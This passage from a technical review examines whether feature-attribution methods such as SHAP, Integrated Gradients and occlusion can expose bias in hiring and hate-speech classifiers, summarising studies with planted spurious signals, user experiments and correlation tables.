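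*InstaSHAP* argues that SHAP's true limitation is its handling of interactions between features, which the impossibility results cannot expose because they vary one feature at a time. The table of women and men with employment gaps is an example. Women and men with gaps all get a SHAP score of zero for sex, so a plot of the scores against sex would be flat for them, even though the model's outputs for the two groups differ by 0.10. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also warns that SHAP dependence plots, which show a feature's scores over many cases, can mislead whenever the model isn't additive.

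### Many explanations instead of one

Auditors usually examine more than one applicant, but Günther and colleagues prove that collecting more explanations does not settle the question for complex models. For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP is uninformative given any finite number of explanations. A person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that person. A deep enough tree can isolate any other applicants in tiny regions that avoid those inputs, and give them any output without changing the explanation.

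SHAP becomes informative if the auditor knows that the tree's depth is limited, because a tree with at most $K$ levels of splits can produce at most $2^K$ different outputs. The Explanation Cards paper adds that a guarantee of local stability, which bounds how much the scores can vary among similar people, would also make SHAP informative, but that users usually get no such guarantee.

Günther and colleagues ask only what a user can rule out with certainty and leave arguments from high probability to future work, so an auditor who accepts strong statistical evidence might learn more than the theorems allow. They also deal only with tables, not text. An explanation counts as "informative" if it excludes anything at all, and what it excludes might have no bearing on discrimination.

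A common way to combine explanations is to average the absolute SHAP values over all applicants and treat a feature with an average near zero as unused. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this is unsound. They construct a function on data points that form a ring, where one feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point even though the output depends on it. This can happen because SHAP mixes feature values from different people, so it runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data. The outputs for those combinations can cancel the feature's effect among real people.

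Their remedy is to explain the artificial combinations too. If the SHAP value is zero for every combination of feature values that individually occur in the data, the model does not use the feature on any of them. The converse also holds, so a single non-zero value proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. This can settle whether a model uses a characteristic at all, but the combination that reveals it might be one that no applicant has.

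In practice, an auditor gets these combinations by shuffling each column of the data independently. The scores will then be small instead of exactly zero, and small scores give a much weaker guarantee. For a model with $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, an average absolute score of at most $\epsilon$ implies that some function which ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$. With 20 features and an average score of 0.001, that bound is 0.4. This is useless to the auditor, because a function that always returned 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.25. To guarantee a typical error of 0.05, the average score would have to be about 0.000006.

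Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a separate result about correlated features, which they apply to fairness audits. When two features carry much the same information, retraining with a different random seed can reverse their order of importance up to half of the time, so no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete in the sense of ranking every feature. They found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. For a lender that retrains its model every month, this is a good reason not to rely on last year's ranking. It is no objection to explaining the one model that rejected a particular applicant, and Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP computes the correct Shapley values for each model. (They also describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. They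 can, as SHAP demonstrates. What the theorem limits is the conclusions one can draw from a method that has both.)

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead to define the question exactly and then evaluate the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. For the 50-year-old applicant, the auditor would submit her CV with ages between 47 and 53 and check how much the outputs vary. The steep and constant models, which no attribution rule could distinguish, give outputs that differ by 0.12 at the first query.

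This makes the audit a behavioural test, since the verdict depends only on the model's outputs. It also uses information that attribution methods discard. In the employment gap example, SHAP uses the model's output for a man with a gap, 0.50, which is the number the auditor needs, but then averages it with the other outputs, which removes the difference.

The number of queries need not be large. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) analyses an auditor who draws random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature of interest, and who reports dependence if any pair gets two different decisions. If a share $\epsilon$ of all pairs get different decisions, the probability of finding none of them in $n$ random pairs is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. To have a 95% chance of detecting dependence that affects 1% of pairs, the auditor needs 299 pairs for any kind of model. The test never reports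 dependence for a model that ignores the feature, but it can miss rarer dependence and would probably pass a model that mistreated one applicant in 100,000.

Explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs if the auditor already knows the model's form. For a linear classifier, Yadav and colleagues show that one counterfactual explanation is enough, provided it is the closest input with the opposite decision. That input differs from the original in exactly the features with non-zero weights, so the auditor only has to check whether the feature of interest has changed. Both approaches assume that the company answers truthfully and runs the same model for the auditor as for its applicants.

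A swap also applies to only one person. In the framework of Günther and colleagues, which covers counterfactuals as well as attributions, a changed input that merely happens to flip the decision is uninformative about other people if the model is complex enough. An auditor who finds that a man with the same CV would have been interviewed has settled this woman's case, but has to run the swap again for the next applicant.

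## Do attributions expose a bias that was planted in the model?

A counterfactual swap can only test a signal that the auditor has thought of, and a hiring model may penalise a phrase or file format that nobody has thought to change. Attributions might help because they score every input feature, including those the auditor doesn't suspect.

To test whether attributions expose a bias, researchers plant one by training a model on data in which some signal predicts the label. They confirm that the model relies on the signal by adding it to inputs and recording the outputs, then check whether the explanation reveals that reliance. Unlike randomizing a whole model, this method changes a single learned association. It also gives the researchers a known correct answer, which an auditor of a vendor's model lacks.

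### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three spurious signals: a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. A spurious signal predicts the label in training data but has no proper connection to the task. Each signal appeared only on training images of one class. For example, the tag marked hand X-rays of children in the pre-puberty category, so a model could recognise the category without using the bones. The other tasks were grading arthritis from knee X-rays and telling ten breeds of dog apart.

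Let $x$ be an image without the signal, $x+s$ the same image with the signal added, $f$ the class that the model predicts, and $j$ the class that the signal marks. The measure of reliance is

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x+s)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Suppose a hiring model accepts 200 CVs that do not mention a women's club, then rejects 180 of them once someone adds a mention of one. Its spurious score is 180/200, or 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

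These thresholds leave out the middle of the range, where many real biases would fall. A model that deducts a little for the word "women's" changes the outcome only for borderline applicants, and might score 0.2. The score is also itself a behavioural audit, since it uses only outputs, and anyone who already knows the signal can compute it without a heatmap.

The experiment compared attribution maps using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomization tests. Adebayo and colleagues read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They looked at three situations:

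- **Known signal:** the spurious model's map of an image with the signal, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Unknown signal:** the spurious and the normal model's maps of an image without the signal, compared with each other. A high score means that the map gives no hint of the bias.
- **False alarm:** the normal model's map of an image with the signal, compared with the ideal map for the spurious model. A high score means that an auditor might suspect a model that ignores the signal.

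These are the results for the hand X-rays.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

All four methods pointed to the tag when it was in the picture and the model relied on it. They were less clear on the knee X-rays, where three of the four scored about 0.5. Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag, but none of the methods found the blur, even in images that contained it. This is a worry for text, because a writing style that runs through a whole CV is more like a blurred background than a tag in the corner.

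Guided Backpropagation had the best score for the known tag, but its maps barely change when the whole network is random. It also had the highest false-alarm score, so it probably highlights a sharp-edged tag whether or not the model uses it. The plain gradient had a similar problem with the dog photographs. The normal model's map resembled the ideal map slightly more than the spurious model's did (0.76 against 0.71), so someone could not have told from one map which kind of model produced it.

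Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. Their results are less clear-cut. Similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak on the scale they use, so the maps from the two models did differ. But equally good models trained from different random starts also produce different maps. An auditor usually has only one model, with no normal version to compare it with, and would have to recognize from a single map that something was wrong.

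### Two hundred reviewers

The same paper tested whether people could do this. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, reviewed a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the most influential training images, and some saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. A control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were as follows.

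| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, each kind of explanation lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so participants doubted the model but did not reject it. Warning participants what sort of problem to look for did not make SmoothGrad more effective. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious model.

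### Confirming a suspicion and making a discovery

Attributions owe part of their reputation to cases where they exposed a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues cite one in which LIME showed that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. They argue that in many such demonstrations the researchers already knew of or suspected the shortcut, which is why these successes don't contradict the evidence that practitioners struggle to find problems this way.

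The difference lies in which input and output are explained. According to their guidance, an attribution can confirm that a model relies on a visible signal if the input contains the signal and the explained output is the class that the signal favours. An auditor who suspects that a hiring model penalises mentions of a women's club can meet both conditions by choosing a CV that mentions one and explaining its rejection score.

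An auditor without one depends on luck. If 2% of CVs contain the phrase that the model penalises, a random sample of 50 explanations will include no such CV 36% of the time, since 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. If the phrase turns up, the auditor still has to recognise it as improper among the other words with high scores. "Women's" would stand out, but the name of a college or a sports club might not. TCAV, the only method that led people to reject the spurious model, can only test concepts that the user names. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only the proper medical concepts, such as parts of the hand, the scores did not reveal that the model relied on a tag.

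### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations often do contain evidence of an unknown signal, and that the measures above are poor at detecting it. They constructed ideal heatmaps, which scored 1.000 for a known signal, 0.991 for an unknown signal and 0.990 for false alarms. Purely random heatmaps scored 0.965, 0.996 and 0.996, so a useless method looks almost perfect on these measures. The demonstration may exaggerate the problem, because SSIM depends on how the maps are scaled, and Adebayo and colleagues found that two random images scored close to zero in their setup.

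As an alternative, Cardozo and colleagues replace the human reader with a classifier:

1. Train 100 models with the planted signal and 100 without it.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind of model each explanation came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and means that the classifier found nothing useful in the explanations. The idea comes from information theory. The lowest average loss a perfect classifier could reach, in bits, is

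$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers rarely got close to that limit, so the paper reports accuracy instead.

On simple drawn shapes, Integrated Gradients scored 0.80 for a planted square, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for noise over the whole image. On three-dimensional shapes, it scored between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three. The classifier was almost as accurate on images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class it marked. People could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

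This shows that a planted bias leaves traces throughout a model's explanations, which corrects the earlier paper. But the result is less useful to an auditor than it seems. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each signal, using 140 models whose status they knew, so the signal was unknown only in that nobody described it to the classifier. To audit a hiring model this way, someone would first have to build dozens of biased and unbiased versions, which requires knowing which bias to plant. The result would also apply only to the model as a whole and wouldn't show which words were responsible.

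### Sentences with a known correct explanation

The experiments so far used images. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built a text dataset in which the words that should matter are known. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia plot summaries of classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In a second, harder dataset, only the words for the subject change, so "Aunt" stays the same. The model has to predict the gender, and only the altered words carry information about it.

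To score an explanation, they rescale the attributions so that none is negative and they sum to 1, and add up the share that falls on altered words:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \sum_j s_j h_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the share of word $j$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the word is one of those altered and 0 otherwise. An explanation that gives 0.9 to one altered word, nothing to another and 0.1 to an ordinary word scores 0.9. Highlighting an irrelevant word therefore lowers the score, but leaving out a relevant one does not.

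Integrated Gradients did best on every version of BERT tested, with LIME and Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values) close behind. But the absolute scores were low, and on the harder dataset most methods put less than a quarter of the attribution on the right words. No method matched a simple baseline that computes each word's correlation with the label without using the model.

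The quality of the explanations depended on BERT's embeddings, which it had learned from large amounts of ordinary text. When Wilming and colleagues trained only the final classification layer, the model reached 98.7% accuracy on the easier dataset. Retraining or fine-tuning the embeddings as well raised accuracy only to 99.8%, but the explanations improved noticeably. Explanations were better still for a small network trained only on these balanced sentences, where input times gradient almost matched the correlation baseline. Wilming and colleagues infer that pretrained embeddings contain gender associations that show up in the attributions.

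These results do not rank the methods by faithfulness, because a faithful attribution can score poorly. Suppose a pretrained model classifies "She prepares dinner in the kitchen" as female partly because of the word "kitchen", and an attribution gives "she" 0.5, "kitchen" 0.4 and "prepares" 0.1. Its mass accuracy is 0.5, even if those numbers describe the model perfectly. A low score can therefore mean that the method is wrong or that the model is biased, and bias is what an auditor is looking for. Wilming and colleagues call their standard of correctness data-centric, and warn that developers cannot tell whether a highlighted word reflects a flaw in the model or some other artefact.

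### Preferences that come from the method

If attributions are less accurate for one group than for another, comparing the explanations of women's and men's results can mislead even when the model treats both alike. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences using six attribution methods, five language models and seven measures of quality. Four measures were versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The other three covered how concentrated the scores were and how much they changed when the input changed slightly. The texts included the GECOBench sentences, pairs of sentences about stereotypes, and criminal records written out as text.

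Of 5,040 combinations, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between male and female texts. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, which statisticians conventionally call a small effect. Differences this large appeared with every method, in between 49% of combinations (Integrated Gradients) and 60% (Integrated Gradients multiplied by the input). Differences were most frequent when the task was to predict gender. The men and women in the criminal records differ in more than their sex, so even a perfect method might produce explanations of unequal quality.

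The cause is harder to establish. Popoola and Sheppard describe one mechanism from earlier work, in which a minority group has few examples in the training data and local approximations of the model are less stable for that group. This cannot explain the results for GECOBench, where the groups are the same size. Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on those balanced sentences, and more than 80% of runs still showed a significant difference. They conclude that the methods themselves contribute. But balanced data does not force a network to process both genders in the same way. A network could label a sentence female if it contains "she" and male otherwise. Deleting "she" would then change the prediction and deleting "he" would not, so even a faithful method would get different scores for the two groups.

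Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, isolate the attribution method's own bias more directly. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. Since no word or position could predict the label, the highest attribution should have fallen on each position about equally often. They measured the departure from that pattern on a scale from 0 to 1. For sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT. On ModernBERT, its highest attribution fell mostly on the first token. Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16, but on ModernBERT it favoured full stops over commas. On average, attributions for ModernBERT were less biased towards particular positions than those for BERT, but more biased towards particular tokens.

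A network trained on random labels may still respond more strongly to its first token, in which case the gradient would correctly describe the effect of small changes. However, the methods disagreed about the same networks, so at least some of them introduced position preferences of their own. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal this, because both were close to zero for every method. Comparing methods was more useful, because in all six pairings of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position preference. However, methods that agreed with one another could still have one.

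The preferences were weaker on a realistic task, recognising statements about causes, where BERT's highest scores fell somewhat more often in the last of three sentences. Even a mild preference could matter in an audit, because many CVs and application forms begin with a name or a title. A method that favours the first token would give "Ms" a high score even if the model didn't use the title.

### What people do with attributions

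An accurate attribution is useful in an audit only if it improves the auditor's judgement. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, studied 37 analysts, some of them professional fraud reviewers, who made 3,735 decisions about risk with the help of a model. They saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in absent features. No version reliably improved accuracy, but three multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5 to 1.6. Standard measures of explanation quality, including a deletion test of faithfulness, did not predict which explanations people would find clear or which would make them confident. The cases concerned fraud, credit and health risks, and nobody asked the analysts about fairness, but explanations that raise confidence without improving accuracy would be dangerous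 in a bias audit too.

Goyal and colleagues did ask participants about fairness in their loan study, where charts exposed a direct penalty for women but not one that ran through women's colleges. The study's two rounds separate discovering a bias from confirming one. In the first round, participants judged ten applicants without any mention of fairness. Before the second, the researchers told them that the model's results for women and men fell short of a common standard of parity. They also told some participants in the college condition how strongly each college was associated with gender, and told others only that models can discriminate through proxies.

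For the direct penalty, this information did not change perceptions of fairness further, because many participants had already noticed the problem. For the proxy, participants without charts recognised the unfairness more often only after learning about both the model's bias and the link between college and gender. Those with charts needed only the general warning about proxies. Attributions thus helped people work out how a bias operated once they knew it existed.

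Knowledge of a bias would normally come from comparing outcomes, and other explanatory material can distract from it. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) planted a blatant bias in a model, which predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for a model that predicted everyone would pass.

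Participants judged eight candidates while seeing the model's predictions. One group also saw accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's characteristics and profiles of similar candidates, all correct but irrelevant to how the model worked. This group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those who saw less. Of the 28 people who saw only the basic information, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, and the proportion was lower among those who saw more. The groups were small, and nobody in any group worked out the full rule.

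None of this material was an attribution. Correll and colleagues left out feature importance scores because they would have shown that the model used only race and gender. A vendor that prepares its own explanations could leave out these scores for the same reason.

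## Do attributions find the biased predictions of hate speech classifiers?

Unlike biases that researchers plant, most real biases come from ordinary training data, and nobody knows in advance which predictions they affect. The hate speech study by Wang and colleagues is the most direct test of whether attributions can find those predictions. It compares attributions with individual unfairness, which is how much a prediction changes when someone swaps the identity words in a text.

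Balkir, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) complained in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* that researchers often don't specify how an explanation is supposed to help address bias. Wang and colleagues test three specific uses: flagging the biased predictions of one model, choosing the fairest of several models, and training a model to be less biased.

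### Scoring the identity words

The texts came from two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. Each comment mentioned a group by race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). The researchers left out comments with slurs for these groups, because a slur is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa as classifiers and asked three larger language models (Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) whether each comment was toxic. They then explained the predictions with 16 variants of 11 attribution methods.

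An attribution scores every word, so the test needs a way to get one number per comment. Sensitive token reliance is the score of whichever identity word has the largest score in absolute terms:

$$\text{reliance}(x) = a_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j \in S} |a_j|$$

Here $S$ is the set of words in the comment that appear on a list of identity words. If a comment mentions "Muslims" twice, with scores of 0.05 and −0.12, its reliance is −0.12.

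Finally, Wang and colleagues correlated reliance with individual unfairness across comments. They did this separately for each group and predicted label (for example, comments about Black people that the model classified as toxic), then averaged the absolute values of the correlations.

### Flagging biased predictions

These are the average correlations for race on Civil Comments.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
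|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion, signed | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Raw attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, signed mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion and the L2 norms did well for most models and kinds of bias, and signed means did much worse. The researchers found the same pattern when they explained how two language models judged the sentiment of 1,000 tweets about men and women. Wang and colleagues conclude that the better methods can effectively identify biased predictions.

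That is a fair description of the BERT results. For Qwen3-4B, even with the best correlation, 0.32, the scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness. Most correlations for the best methods were statistically significant, but with 1,000 comments even a correlation of 0.06 would be significant. Averaging absolute values also makes the signed methods look more useful than they are. If a method's scores rose with unfairness for one group and fell with it for another, both results would count in its favour, but an auditor without swap results wouldn't know whether to inspect the comments with the highest scores or the lowest.

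Wang and colleagues found no clear link between the ability to detect bias and faithfulness on masking tests. The BERT results support this. The absolute version of occlusion had the highest correlation with unfairness but ranked second to last on comprehensiveness, and across the 15 variants the rank correlation between the two measures is about zero. But for Qwen3-4B the same correlation is 0.56, so the conclusion is less secure for that model.

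### Biased or merely undecided?

A simple rule for auditing Qwen3-4B is to flag the half of its predictions in which the identity words have the largest gradients, measured by the L2 norm. Among 4,000 predictions about race, average individual unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other half, so the flagged half contained 98% of the total unfairness.

One possible explanation has little to do with race. Suppose that changing "Black" to "white" raises the logit for "toxic" by 0.5 relative to the other answer in two different comments. If the probability of "toxic" was 0.50 for the first comment and 0.99 for the second, it rises to 0.62 and 0.994. The model responds equally to race in both, but individual unfairness is 30 times as large in the first. Gradients of the probability also shrink as it approaches 0 or 1, in the same way for every word, so the gradient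 rule may be partly sorting comments by how close their probabilities are to 0.5.

Ranking the predictions by the model's confidence alone would test this, as would ranking them by the gradient for a word like "the". If either found biased predictions as well as the score on the identity word does, that score would add nothing. The study includes neither comparison. Grouping the results by predicted label doesn't solve the problem, because confidence also varies among comments with the same label. Finding borderline predictions is still useful because a swap can reverse them, but an auditor could find them without any attribution.

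### Choosing the fairest model

A company might want to compare several versions of a classifier before deploying one. Wang and colleagues had seven versions each of BERT and RoBERTa (the original and six they had tried to make less biased) and four prompts for each of the larger models. They ranked the versions by average absolute reliance, computed on a small validation set (500 comments each for race and gender, 200 for religion), and checked the ranking against individual unfairness on the test set.

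No attribution method consistently matched the competing approach of measuring individual unfairness directly on the validation set. For the larger models, the direct measurement ranked all four prompts correctly. It has an advantage because the test set results use the same measure, but an auditor who can run the models has that advantage too. The researchers suggest that debiasing changes how a model's attributions behave, so scores from different versions of the model are not comparable even when scores within one version are.

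Choosing a classifier by a swap test can also leave larger gaps between groups. One debiasing method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds training comments with the identity words swapped. For race, it cut BERT's average individual unfairness from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But the gap between the false negative rates (the shares of toxic comments missed) for comments about Black and white people grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points. Neither attributions nor swaps on the validation set predicted such group gaps better than chance, so an auditor has to measure them separately, with labelled comments.

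Work outside hate speech also suggests that explanations are a poor guide to which model is fairer. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) compared models that predict occupations from biographies and violations from human rights cases, and found fairness and explainability to be "orthogonal". They judged the explanations on plausibility.

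In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) looked at faithfulness instead. They took a model that predicts which human rights a case concerns and added a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes. The difference in positive predictions between cases that mention ethnic minorities and other cases hardly changed (from 0.119 to 0.117). In all five training runs, SHAP explanations became less faithful on the sufficiency test, which keeps only the top-scored words. An auditor who saw only the explanations would have known that something had changed and might have mistaken it for a change in fairness. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge that, because fairness never improved, the experiment can't show whether attributions would reflect a real improvement.

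### Penalising scores on identity words

Attributions can also serve as a training signal. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) trained toxicity models to give identity terms such as "gay" little attribution. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did something similar with BERT, to make it consider the context in which such words appear. Wang and colleagues use the general form

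$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average attribution on identity words and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose $\alpha$ by balancing accuracy against whichever measure of fairness they wanted to improve.

The penalty consistently reduced gaps in false negative rates, usually with little loss of accuracy, but its other effects varied. With Integrated Gradients as the penalty, for example, BERT's racial gap in false negatives fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell by one point. The gap in false positives rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the version chosen to keep that gap small. Combining a penalty with counterfactual data augmentation reduced average individual unfairness for race to 0.001 points.

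That last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the training and the test focus on the same kind of words. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* describes a model trained not to react to "Muslim" that still classifies a harmless statement as hate speech because of the word "quran". A test that swaps only "Muslim" would miss this. *Power of Explanations* (2022) tries to avoid the problem by automatically identifying, during training, which words to penalise.

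Training on attributions could also hide a bias from the auditor. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers deliberately trained models to give sensitive features low scores while the predictions stayed biased. In their own debiased BERT models, occlusion and most of the L2 norms still tracked individual unfairness about as well as before. Attention weights tracked it much less well, particularly when the training penalty was also based on attention. An auditor should therefore ask which attribution method, if any, the vendor used in training, and use a different one. None of these models was trained to deceive, so the results give little assurance about a vendor who deliberately hides bias.

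Reducing bias in a classifier's predictions doesn't make its explanations equally good for every group. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, measured how closely attributions matched the words people had highlighted in hateful posts. The match still differed between groups after they had debiased the predictions.

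### Asking a language model instead

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, asking a language model whether each of the 4,000 predictions about race was biased. Qwen3-4B judged its own answers, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B judged the same ones. In a second version, the judge named the five words that had most influenced the answer, and the researchers flagged the prediction if any of them was an identity word.

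| Rule | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B asked about bias | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B asked about bias | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B names five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B names five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient L2 norm, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

The 86 predictions that Qwen3-4B labeled biased were much less biased than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but it missed most of the unfairness, since the predictions it labeled unbiased still averaged 2.35 points.

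The comparison slightly favored the gradient rule, which had access to the model's weights and a list of identity words, while the judges had neither. The prompt also referred to "your previous answer", although for GPT-OSS-120B that answer came from another model. Both judges are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so these figures are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

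Two papers give more general reasons for caution about using language models to judge bias. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found that typos and informal spelling make the models more likely to judge a text biased. Across four judges, verdicts flipped from neutral to "biased" significantly more often than the reverse, though the effect was weaker in the more robust judges. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) raises the concern that a judge's own social biases may affect what it counts as bias.

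A model's stated reasons can still suggest what to test. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four current language models 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published test set, with each template filled in for seven groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

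Wang and Song then compared the reasons the models gave. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as hostility to a group. This kind of contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 had missed hate against women. Wang and Song treat the reasons as stated criteria, which may differ from what the model computes.

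One possible explanation was that the models did not treat sex as a protected characteristic. The researchers tested this by adding a definition that lists sex as one. Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Its gap for immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention, rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The researchers needed only the models' outputs to find the bias with swaps, identify a possible source from the stated reasons, and test one version of that explanation.

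### Six annotators and 48 comments

In the automatic tests, a program reads the scores. Wang and colleagues also asked six people to look at attributions for 48 comments about race and rate, from 1 to 5, how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The table shows how closely those ratings followed individual unfairness and how easy people found the explanations to interpret.

| Method | Correlation with unfairness | Interpretability (1 to 5) |
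|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.433 | 2.92 |
| Raw attention weights | 0.402 | 2.26 |
| Occlusion, signed | 0.342 | 2.78 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.254 | 2.52 |
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 0.123 | 3.18 |
| Input times gradient, signed mean | −0.078 | 2.44 |

Annotators found the L2 norm of input times gradient the easiest to interpret, but it was one of the least useful methods for detecting bias. Four of the six said unsigned scores helped them more than signed ones. With so few comments, the ranking of the methods is uncertain. If each comment counts once, the 95% interval for the best correlation runs from about 0.17 to 0.64. No group rated the predictions without seeing explanations, so the study can't show how much of the annotators' success came from the attributions rather than from reading the comments.

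### When does an attribution save work?

The main test measures bias by individual unfairness, which is itself calculated from counterfactual swaps. An attribution is therefore useful only if it takes less effort than the swaps or works where they do not.

Wang and colleagues report how long each method takes per comment, so one can estimate the time for 4,000 comments. They do not time the swaps, but attention weights come from a single ordinary pass through the model, so a prediction on a swapped comment should take no longer than computing the attention weights.

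| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One swap per comment | At most 1.8 minutes | At most 7.5 minutes |
| Gradient | 1.7 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.3 minutes | 2 hours |
| KernelSHAP | 9 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Occlusion of every word | 22 minutes | 4.7 hours |

With two groups, swapping every comment is about as fast as computing gradients on BERT and at least twice as fast on Qwen3-4B. It would also be faster than using gradients to choose which half of the comments to swap. An auditor could speed up occlusion by removing only the identity words, but that takes about as many predictions as a swap and only estimates the swap's result.

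Each comment needs only one gradient computation regardless of the number of groups, while comparing seven groups requires six swaps. Gradients therefore use less compute when there are many groups. On Qwen3-4B, the gradient is faster from about four groups.

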